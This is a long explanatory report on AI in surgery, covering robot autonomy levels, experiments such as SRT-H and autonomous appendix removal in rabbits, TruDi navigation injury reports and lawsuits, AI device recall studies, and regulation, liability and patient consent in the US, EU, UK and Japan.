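Researchers usually grade surgical robots' autonomy from Level 0 or 1 to Level 5. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded 49 robots with US clearance as of December 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Robots that place dental implants exist at both Level 1 and Level 2, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*.

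| Level | What the robot does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci, on some scales |
| 1, robot assistance | May steady or restrict a tool that the surgeon controls throughout | The da Vinci, on Lee and colleagues' scale; dental robots that guide a hand-held drill |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a set task automatically | Senhance (camera control); AquaBeam (removes prostate tissue with a water jet); dental robots that drill |
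| 3, conditional autonomy | Also proposes a plan for the individual patient | TSolution One (mills bone for joint surgery); ARTAS iX (harvests hair follicles) |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes decisions and operates under supervision | None cleared |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a surgeon | None cleared |

Autonomy levels are hard to compare between papers. Lee and colleagues put the da Vinci at Level 1, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, classes most commercial systems as Level 0. A higher level also doesn't mean more danger, since the hair robot is at Level 3 and the water jet that cuts into the prostate is only at Level 2. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

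The levels also barely reflect how much a movement depends on live AI perception. A bone-milling robot follows a plan made from a scan, on tissue that keeps its shape, whereas a robot working from video on soft tissue has to keep recognising what is in front of it.

### Cameras that follow the instruments

Maestro, from the Paris company Moon Surgical, has two robotic arms that stand beside the operating table. One holds the endoscope and the other can hold tissue aside, while the surgeon operates with ordinary laparoscopic instruments. Its optional ScoPilot software finds the instruments in the picture and moves the endoscope to keep the active one well framed. Moon Surgical trained the software on annotated recordings of real operations, according to *Laparoscopic Roux-en-Y Gastric Bypass with the Maestro™ System*. ScoPilot probably counts as Level 2 by Lee and colleagues' definitions.

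Medical Device Developments reports that surgeons have used Maestro in more than 1,100 operations in the US and Europe, and that the FDA has authorised a plan for future ScoPilot updates. In *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Azagury, Mercoli and colleagues (2026) compared 79 gallbladder removals using Maestro with the 79 that the same two surgeons had done just before. The average time was 29 minutes in both groups, but the standard deviation was 35% smaller with Maestro. The device caused no complications, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

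More predictable operating times would help hospitals plan their day. But several long operations in the earlier group caused much of the difference, and those patients were somewhat heavier on average. ScoPilot was also only one part of the system, so the result can't show whether automatic camera movement helped.

The camera should not always follow an instrument, because the surgeon may be using that instrument only to hold tissue out of the way. In simulated gallbladder surgery, the simplest version of Gao and colleagues' system made an average of 23.8 wrong camera adjustments per operation, compared with 1.6 for the full version. The full version recognises what each instrument is doing to which tissue, takes account of the stage of the operation, and uses patterns from recordings of where surgeons look.

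In live pigs, the full version ran without intervention for 90.8% of the operation with an expert surgeon and 76.6% with a less experienced one, who needed four manual interventions. Gao and colleagues also compared the software with a human camera assistant, using one 80-frame sample from each, and found that the picture moved less than half as much with the software.

The reported comparison of operating times makes the software look too good. It gives 25.8 minutes for automatic assistance and 21.0 for the human assistant, but 25.8 is the average of two operations on different pigs. In the one pig that had both kinds of assistance, one for each kidney, the operation with the software took 35.4 minutes, partly because the lens had to be cleaned. With so few operations, chance and the swollen bowel may explain the gap as much as the software does.

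### Boundaries that resist or stop an instrument

A virtual boundary marks off a region that the robot's controller keeps instruments out of. The surgeon still steers, but the robot pushes back or stops when an instrument's tip reaches the edge. Cho and colleagues note that this works only if the robot's coordinates are accurately aligned with the patient's anatomy.

Suppose the team sets a boundary 2 mm from the wall of an artery. The controller enforces it around the place where the software puts the artery. If the software puts the wall 2 mm further from the instrument than it really is, then

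real clearance = planned margin − position error = 2 mm − 2 mm = 0

If the boundary is set 2 mm from the artery and the system misjudges the artery's position by 2 mm, the instrument can touch the artery just as the boundary begins to act. With a 3 mm error, it would already be 1 mm past the wall. A 2 mm error in the opposite direction would stop the surgeon 4 mm from the artery, which could leave tumour behind.

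Only errors towards the artery reduce the margin. If the typical total error is 2 mm, normally distributed and equally large in every direction, it uses up the whole margin in about 4% of cases. With the typical error of 3.8 mm calculated earlier for a tumour overlay, this rises to 18%. Reducing it to 1% would require a margin of about 5 mm, which is often more room than a surgeon has beside a vessel or nerve.

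The instrument can also go past the boundary before it stops. A boundary that acts like a spring pushes back with a force F = kx, where *x* is how far the instrument has gone past the edge and *k* is the stiffness. At a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, a surgeon pushing with 2 newtons moves the instrument 2 mm past the edge. A hard stop avoids this, but a delay of 100 milliseconds lets an instrument moving at 10 mm a second travel another 1 mm.

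Boundaries therefore suit bone much better than soft tissue, where they would have to move with the organ. They also can't protect a structure that the software has missed. The pituitary model in the London trial initially missed 86% of the carotid artery pixels, so a boundary built from its masks would have been mostly gaps. A surgeon who has felt the robot push back elsewhere might assume that the tissue is safe wherever the robot moves freely.

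### The SRT-H gallbladder experiments

In July 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University published *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment in which a robot performed surgical steps by itself. A da Vinci robot completed these steps on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had encountered in training. The organs had been removed from the animals, so there was no breathing or blood flow.

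The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery, a part of gallbladder removal that the team divided into 17 tasks. It did not remove a whole gallbladder, although ZME Science and others reported that it had.

SRT-H uses two neural networks, both trained on human demonstrations. Every three seconds, a planner uses the five latest endoscope frames to choose an instruction in words, such as to grab the gallbladder. The second network turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. If the planner decides that something has gone wrong, it replaces the normal instruction with a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer.

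To teach these corrections, the team deliberately put the robot into bad situations, such as a missed grasp, and recorded how a person recovered. The project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders and shows the robot recovering after the clip applier had aimed at both tubes instead of one. The robot corrected itself about six times per gallbladder.

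The planner recognised the need for a correction with 95% accuracy but chose the right one only 70% of the time, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. It reassesses the scene three seconds later, so it can recover from an error such as a missed grasp, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct.

People still loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for scissors, as an assistant does in ordinary robotic surgery. Nobody had to correct the robot's movements, though a supervisor could have done so by voice or touchscreen. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It also relied on wrist cameras that are too bulky to fit through keyhole ports.

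Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. A robot that succeeds at each task 99% of the time would complete all 17 tasks in sequence only 84% of the time. Kim and colleagues' term "step-level autonomy" describes the result more accurately than the headlines did.

### Appendix removal in live rabbits

Yee and colleagues went further in September 2026 by testing a robot on living animals. They clipped sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. They used the demonstrations to train software that controlled two general-purpose robot arms, then tested it on four other rabbits.

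The robot completed the appendix removal in three of the four rabbits. In each, it gripped and lifted the appendix, then cut it with electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety program stopped one arm at the handover because its joints were badly positioned, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up.

The surgeon had a larger role than in the SRT-H experiments, placing the instruments and pressing a key to tell the software which stage the operation had reached. The surgeon could also take over at any moment. The software was supposed to recognise the stages from video, but its estimates matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, using these estimates had cut the success rate from 81% to 25%. Yee and colleagues therefore don't claim full autonomy.

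The current could come on only if the software's request had passed a threshold twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's interlock was released. These safeguards make it unlikely that the current will come on by accident in mid-air, but among them only the operator can check whether the right tissue is between the jaws.

### Intuitive's path to supervised autonomy

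In July 2026, Intuitive (2026) set out a five-layer plan for AI in which each layer builds on the one below. The first three layers cover data, insights and guidance during the operation. In the fourth, "augmented dexterity", software would begin to affect the instruments, which Intuitive describes as AI-assisted precision and control. The fifth is supervised autonomy, which the company says would extend what surgeons can do while preserving their control and accountability.

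Intuitive has an advantage in data because surgeons have performed more than 20 million operations with its da Vinci robots. Its researchers have built models that answer questions about surgical video, including why a surgeon made a choice and what should come next. In early tests, these models did much better than general-purpose AI, but they are still far from being able to move an instrument safely.

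"Supervised autonomy" is also the name of Level 3 on a scale in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, but Intuitive doesn't tie its layers to any scale. The plan doesn't explain how a surgeon would notice and stop a wrong movement.

### Whether the surgeon can stop it in time

On today's da Vinci, the surgeon starts every instrument movement by hand and so knows what should happen next. When AI controls the movement, a supervisor has to work out what the robot is about to do, recognise that it is wrong and stop it before the instrument reaches the tissue.

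The rabbit robot had a speed limit of 50 mm a second. At that speed, an instrument crosses a 2 mm margin in 0.04 seconds, faster than anyone can react. If a surgeon needs one second to notice the error and press stop, the robot would have to move at 2 mm a second or less to stay within that margin. The arms took 0.085 seconds to begin responding to a movement command. If a stop command took as long, an instrument at top speed would travel about another 4 mm after the surgeon pressed the button.

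The claim that the surgeon stays in control is therefore reasonable for slow movements with plenty of room, but not for the last few millimetres beside an artery. Even the slower-moving camera in the pig experiment touched the bowel before anyone took over. Near delicate tissue, a robot needs a low speed limit and automatic stops. The stops in the rabbit experiment monitored the arms' joints and the entry points, so they could detect a mechanical problem but not a mechanically normal movement towards the wrong structure.

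Surgeons can have much more control before an irreversible action than during it. SRT-H already has to wait while a person swaps the clip applier for scissors, and a surgeon could use that pause to check every clip before allowing the cut. Cho and colleagues suggest simulating the robot's next movement so that the surgeon can preview it. They also describe a system for drilling screw holes in the spine, in which the surgeon and robot shared control and did better together than either did alone. As with an overlay, the surgeon should see the unlabeled image before the software's labels.

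## Reported injuries, regulatory approval and legal responsibility

The best-known injuries linked to AI guidance in surgery involve TruDi, a navigation system for sinus operations. TruDi shows the surgeon where the tip of a hand-held instrument lies on a scan of the patient's head, but it is not a surgical robot. US regulators have received reports of at least ten injuries since TruDi gained AI features in 2021, but no one has established whether the AI contributed to any of them.

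### TruDi before and after AI

Acclarent (2021), then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched the AI features as TruSeg and TruPath. Together, they identify parts of the patient's anatomy on the scan and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

TruDi locates the instrument separately, by electromagnetic tracking, after the team has registered the scan to the patient. According to Innolitics' copy of the US clearance for a later version, TruDi V3, the system updates the position of the instrument's tip ten times a second and uses a tracker on the patient's forehead to compensate for head movements.

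TruDi had been on sale for about three years before AI was added to it. In that time, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, at least ten of which describe injuries between late 2021 and November 2025.

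In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case, the fluid that surrounds the brain leaked from the patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

### Two strokes and two lawsuits

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty on 23 June 2022. In this procedure, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and then a stroke. Doctors removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she still had trouble walking and using her left arm.

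In court, Ralph's lawyer cited the surgeon's records as evidence that Dean did not realise how close his instruments were to the carotid artery. A court order keeps those records private, so Reuters could not check them.

Dean also used TruDi in a sinuplasty on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. She alleges that her carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day. She also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology despite a warning from Dean. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it measured, because a target for outlining anatomy would not cover errors in the instrument's position.

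Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. Dean's lawyer said patient privacy and the litigation prevented him from commenting. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Integra says he no longer consults on the product.

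Before suing, Ralph asked a court to let her question Acclarent about who had supplied the AI and why the company had added it. She wanted to find out whether the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves or the device was at fault, as eDiscovery Today's *Mandamus Relief* (2024) explains. Acclarent offered to disclose in a sworn statement who had supplied the AI and whether the FDA had approved it, but she turned this down, according to Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*. The trial court sided with Ralph in April 2024, but a Texas appeals court overruled it in June, in an opinion by Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*. The ruling was about questioning a company before a lawsuit and did not address whether the AI was defective.

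Both lawsuits were still pending when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026. Two days later, Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the two sides in an AI surgery case to settle a dispute over evidence themselves. The case is probably Fernihough's, since she sued in that court and Ralph sued in a state court.

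### Why the reports can't establish a rate or a cause

Reports involving TruDi rose from eight in three years to a hundred in about four years. That is an increase from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, or about nine times as many. The rate of reports per operation is unknown because there is no public count of operations with TruDi. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, that rate did not change.

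The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of incidents. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event, while other events go unreported. A recall or a lawsuit can prompt hospitals to report problems that they would previously have ignored. Some reports of AI errors also turn out to describe something else. Medtronic told Reuters that its own review of 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms found only one missed event.

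A reliable injury rate would help courts as well as regulators. Suppose an update raised injuries from one to three per 1,000 operations and nothing else changed. Two of every three injuries after the update would be due to it. For an *r*-fold increase, the share is (r − 1)/r, which exceeds one half when the rate more than doubles. A court could then find that the update probably caused a particular injury, unless other evidence suggested a different cause. No one can do this calculation for TruDi because no reliable injury rate is available.

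TruDi can also show the wrong position for several reasons other than a fault in its AI. In November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 TruDi suction instruments because they were incorrectly calibrated. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists damage to the carotid artery among the possible results.

A second recall followed in September 2023 because one software version displayed the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) in the wrong position. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention AI. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a corrected version. An update can therefore introduce a position error even if its AI features work as intended. No public information links either recall to the operations on Ralph and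 Fernihough.

Some error is also normal, and TruDi's specification allows a root-mean-square error of 2 mm. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in every direction, a system that just meets this specification will be more than 4 mm off in about 0.7% of readings. Errors in bench tests were much smaller, but a slipped forehead tracker or a poor registration could make them larger in a patient.

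None of this rules out the AI as a cause of the injuries, since it could have outlined an artery wrongly or suggested a path that made a surgeon less cautious. The two Texas cases alone can't settle the question, partly because the same surgeon performed both operations, so they are not independent tests of the device.

### What an investigator would need

Good logs could separate most of these explanations.

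| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Software version and active AI features | Was the AI running, and had an update changed it? |
| Sensor readings with exact times | Was the tracking wrong, or was the display late? |
| Registration points and later checks on visible landmarks | Was the scan out of place? |
| Instrument serial number and calibration | Did the instrument have a known fault? |
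| Original scan, AI outlines and manual edits | Did the software mislabel the artery? |
| Endoscope video and navigation screen, on one clock | What could the surgeon see, and what did the surgeon do next? |

An investigator could then replay the operation with the AI features removed. If the instrument's tip still appeared in the wrong place, the AI did not cause the position error, although its outlines or suggested path might have influenced the surgeon. A scan taken after the injury would help show where the tip had really been.

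The position data is easy to store. At ten readings a second, a two-hour operation produces 72,000 positions, which fit in a few megabytes. Video takes up far more space, but many hospitals already record it. Access is a bigger problem, because if only the manufacturer can read the logs, an injured patient depends on the company for the evidence against it. The hospital should therefore keep a copy in a readable format. Companies should also publish how many operations surgeons have done with each software version, because nobody can calculate an injury rate from individual logs alone.

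### How often AI devices are recalled

In US law, a recall can mean correcting a device, such as with a software update, or removing it from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices of all kinds against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of authorisation, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same main route.

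The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. After allowing for how long each device had been on sale, Lee and colleagues found that only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year and 8.2% within five years. The share of early recalls is high partly because many AI devices are new. When the researchers collected their data in November 2024, a device cleared early that year could not yet have had a recall in its third year.

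The figure of 182 is not a count of separate AI failures. The researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered. Physical and biochemical hazards accounted for 27 recalls, many of which may have had nothing to do with AI. The largest group, with 109 recalls, was diagnostic or measurement errors, the category closest to a misplaced overlay.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Tinglong Dai, who led the research, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. The link looks less certain in a later study by Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. It found recalls for 7.8% of devices known to have no clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, devices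 with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) is compatible with no difference.

The second study's clearest result was that companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. After adjustment, the risk of recall was 4.45 times as high for the combined devices (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66). Surgical navigation systems and robots also combine software with cameras and sensors, and any of these can fail. However, neither study gives a recall rate for surgical guidance, and about three-quarters of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample were for radiology.

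### Three routes to the US market

The FDA has three main routes for authorising a device, and they differ greatly in the evidence they require.

| Route | For which devices | Main evidence | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | Comparison with the older device, often through bench and software tests | TruDi V3 |
| De Novo | New types of device with low to moderate risk | Tests showing that specific controls can manage the risks, sometimes with clinical data | TESSA |
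| Premarket approval | Those with the highest risk | Direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | Claire |

The clearance of TruDi V3 shows how little the 510(k) route can require. The FDA received the application on 23 June 2023 and cleared the product 28 days later. The company did not have to submit clinical data. It compared V3 with TruDi V2 and measured an average position error of 0.55 mm on the bench and 1.2 mm in simulated use. The new version let users edit the segmentation by hand and displayed the path to the target in 3D, but the clearance summary lists no separate test of how accurately the software outlines anatomy. This clearance came almost two years after the AI launch, so it doesn't show how the FDA assessed the original AI features.

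The De Novo route is for products with no suitable older device for comparison. Smith+Nephew used it for TESSA, which lays a 3D model from a CT or MRI scan over live video during keyhole joint surgery (Eydis, 2026, *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*). The first product of its kind sets the conditions for later ones, which can use the quicker 510(k) route.

The FDA's conditions can be demanding. For DeepView, a system that marks deep burns, the agency required measurements of segmentation accuracy, separate results for different patient groups, and evidence that doctors assess burns better with the system than without it, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The last requirement would be especially useful for surgical overlays, because marking tissue accurately doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

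Premarket approval is rare for surgical AI. Claire, the machine that scans removed breast tissue, needed a trial in patients to get this approval. Of the 86 AI devices that Innolitics counted between April and June 2026, 84 used the 510(k) route, two used De Novo and none needed premarket approval. An ordinary 510(k) review took a median of 170.5 days, while the two De Novo reviews took 328 and 485 days. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to argue that their products resemble older ones.

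### Changing the software after clearance

A company may want to retrain its model after clearance, for example because hospitals have bought a new camera. A significant change normally needs another FDA review, but a 2022 US law lets the FDA authorise a set of future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

The plan has three parts: the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one (including the results the new version must achieve), and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. It can't do so if the version fails or the change goes beyond the plan. For example, a plan for a program that marks bile ducts might cover retraining on video from a new endoscope, but extending the program to mark the ureter would probably need a new review.

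Companies should have to meet a separate minimum in the plan's tests for difficult cases and for each supported camera, because an update can raise the average result while making the program much worse for the patients who most need help. Suppose a program finds 60% of the bile duct in the tenth of patients with severe inflammation and 82% in everyone else, for an average of about 80%. An update that changes these figures to 40% and 87% would raise the average to about 82% and pass a test of the average alone.

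Twelve of the 86 devices in Innolitics' count had such a plan, but Medtronic's Instrument Exit Point did not. In surgery, a plan should also require the company to tell the surgical team what an update has changed before they first operate with it, because surgeons get used to how a system behaves and may rely on something it no longer does well.

### Criticism of the FDA and the government's reply

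Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach "is not up to the task" of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective. He mainly objects that companies can get an AI product cleared by comparing it with an older device that had no AI. Companies don't have to test most such products on patients.

Five current and former FDA scientists also told Reuters that the agency had lost much of its expertise. One unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists to layoffs and resignations in early 2025. They had tried to "break" companies' models by testing them in varied clinical situations. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled.

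The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, replied that the FDA holds AI to the same rigorous standards as any other device, that patient safety is its highest priority, and that it is still recruiting digital health specialists. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked about the recall study, the department said it "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

The department's reply about standards doesn't answer Everhart's objection, because he was criticising the standard itself. The department also didn't identify a mistake in the recall study, which used the FDA's own public database. But the critics haven't shown that the staff cuts have let unsafe products through. The FDA authorised 91 AI devices in the second quarter of 2025 and 86 in the same quarter a year later, so the pace has barely changed, but these counts don't measure how thorough the reviews were.

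Requiring a trial that measures injuries before every clearance would be unrealistic, because showing that a product prevents a rare injury can take thousands of patients. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the company provides confirmatory data. This would suit surgical guidance well. A company could enter the market after a study of accuracy and surgeons' decisions, but would then have to collect results from routine operations to keep its clearance.

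### What surgeons in SAGES propose

*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a working draft by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), argues that surgical AI needs stricter rules than most diagnostic software. A surgeon can't undo a cut, whereas a radiologist can often look at a scan again. The draft proposes three levels of risk.

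Low-risk products, such as training simulators and planning software that gives no live guidance, would need basic safety and usability tests. Products that guide surgeons during an operation would count as moderate risk. Their makers would have to run clinical studies at several sites, test how surgeons use the product, check for bias between groups of patients and report on performance every quarter. They would also agree in advance how bad results must be for the product to be taken off the market.

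The high-risk group would include systems that can start an irreversible action by themselves. These would need extensive clinical trials, monthly reports, compulsory registries and automatic shutdown triggers. Guzman and colleagues also want surgical societies to help choose the measures of success, so that a company must show, for example, that its software correctly recognises the critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery.

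The proposal addresses the right weaknesses but doesn't clearly separate moderate from high risk. It rates "real-time surgical guidance" as moderate risk and "AI-guided critical anatomical navigation" as high risk, but TruDi fits both descriptions, as does an overlay that marks the bile duct. The draft also leaves blank the number of operations that a high-risk trial must include, which would largely determine whether a small company could afford to develop such a product.

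### Rules in the EU, the UK and Japan

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An overlay that marks bile ducts could plausibly be class IIb or class III, depending on what its maker says it is for.

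For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the product before the company can sell it. The company must evaluate the clinical evidence but doesn't always have to run a new trial. After launch, it must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner if a patient dies.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for AI in devices that a notified body must assess. They cover training data quality, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The original text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028. Under either date, surgical AI on sale in December 2026 doesn't have to meet them yet. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed leaving most of these requirements to medical device law. It would be a real loss if that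 change removed the duty to keep logs, given how hard the TruDi cases have been to investigate.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still applies regulations written in 2002, which put some software in a lower risk class than EU rules do. It also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had to actively collect safety data after a device's launch and report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. The MHRA runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how the rules should apply to new AI products.

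Japan has regulated standalone medical software since 2014. The PMDA reviews higher-risk products and asks for the strongest evidence when a company claims that its software reduces injuries. Matching the evidence to the claim is sensible, but surgeons may still use a program approved only for display as if it gave advice. Since 2020, Japan has also let companies agree on a plan for future changes when they seek approval, much as the US does.

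### Surgeon, hospital or manufacturer

More than one party can be legally responsible when AI guidance contributes to an injury, for example when a program labels the main bile duct as the cystic duct and the surgeon cuts it.

A court would usually ask whether the surgeon acted as a reasonably careful surgeon would have. A surgeon who cut the duct without the usual anatomical checks would have a weak defence, because a coloured label doesn't replace those checks. The defence would be weaker still if the program's instructions excluded severely inflamed gallbladders and the surgeon used it on one. Ignoring a correct warning could also count against a surgeon, especially once such software becomes standard.

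The hospital may be liable for the mistakes of surgeons it employs. It can also be at fault for its own failure to train the team, install a safety update or remove a recalled instrument. The manufacturer may be liable if the design was unreasonably dangerous, or if it knew that the program failed on inflamed tissue and did not warn surgeons. In the US, the duty to warn usually runs to the doctor, not directly to the patient.

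Even identifying the manufacturer can be difficult. Acclarent says it neither designed nor made TruDi. The FDA's recall record lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer", while the clearance summary for V3 names Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, as the applicant. A separate supplier may have provided the AI. Bishop asks how courts will divide liability between the AI supplier, the company that built it into a product and the healthcare provider. Courts may give one of the first answers in the TruDi lawsuits, unless the parties settle.

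In the US, the approval route also affects a patient's chances in court. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design or warnings. It had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance through the 510(k) route does not generally block such claims. Moving surgical AI to premarket approval, as the SAGES draft suggests for some products, would produce better evidence but could therefore leave injured patients with fewer ways to sue the manufacturer.

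The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make such claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, the court can presume the point when the patient shows it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. In the UK, it remains unclear whether software sold on its own counts as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

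Surgeons are likely to get most of the blame in practice if companies describe every product as an aid and leave the final decision to the surgeon. Blaming the surgeon is fair only if he or she had a realistic chance to notice the software's mistake. When software shows a plausible but wrong instrument position deep inside the head, the surgeon may have nothing else to check it against.

### What patients should be told

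In the UK, doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Some US states use a similar test, while others base the duty on what doctors normally disclose. Since January 2026, Texas has also required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

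Telling patients only that "AI may be used" is of little help, because the software might only measure the length of an operation or might move an instrument. The surgeon should explain in a few sentences what the software does, whether it is approved for this operation, and what the team will do if it fails. Patients should also hear about any known weakness that applies to them, such as poor performance after earlier surgery in the same place, but they don't need a Dice score. If the overlay is only a minor aid and the surgeon would operate the same way without it, a brief mention is enough.

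If the system is experimental, the patient should also know how many people have had the operation with it, that its benefits are unproven, and that refusing it won't affect the rest of their care. If the hospital wants to use the video to train future software, it should ask for permission separately, so that a patient can accept the operation and decline the recording.

Surgeons should also tell patients before the operation about any payments from the company that makes the system, even if a public database lists them. A patient deciding whether to trust a surgeon's recommendation would reasonably want to know. Such payments are common because companies need surgeons' advice to develop products, and they don't show that a surgeon chose the wrong device.
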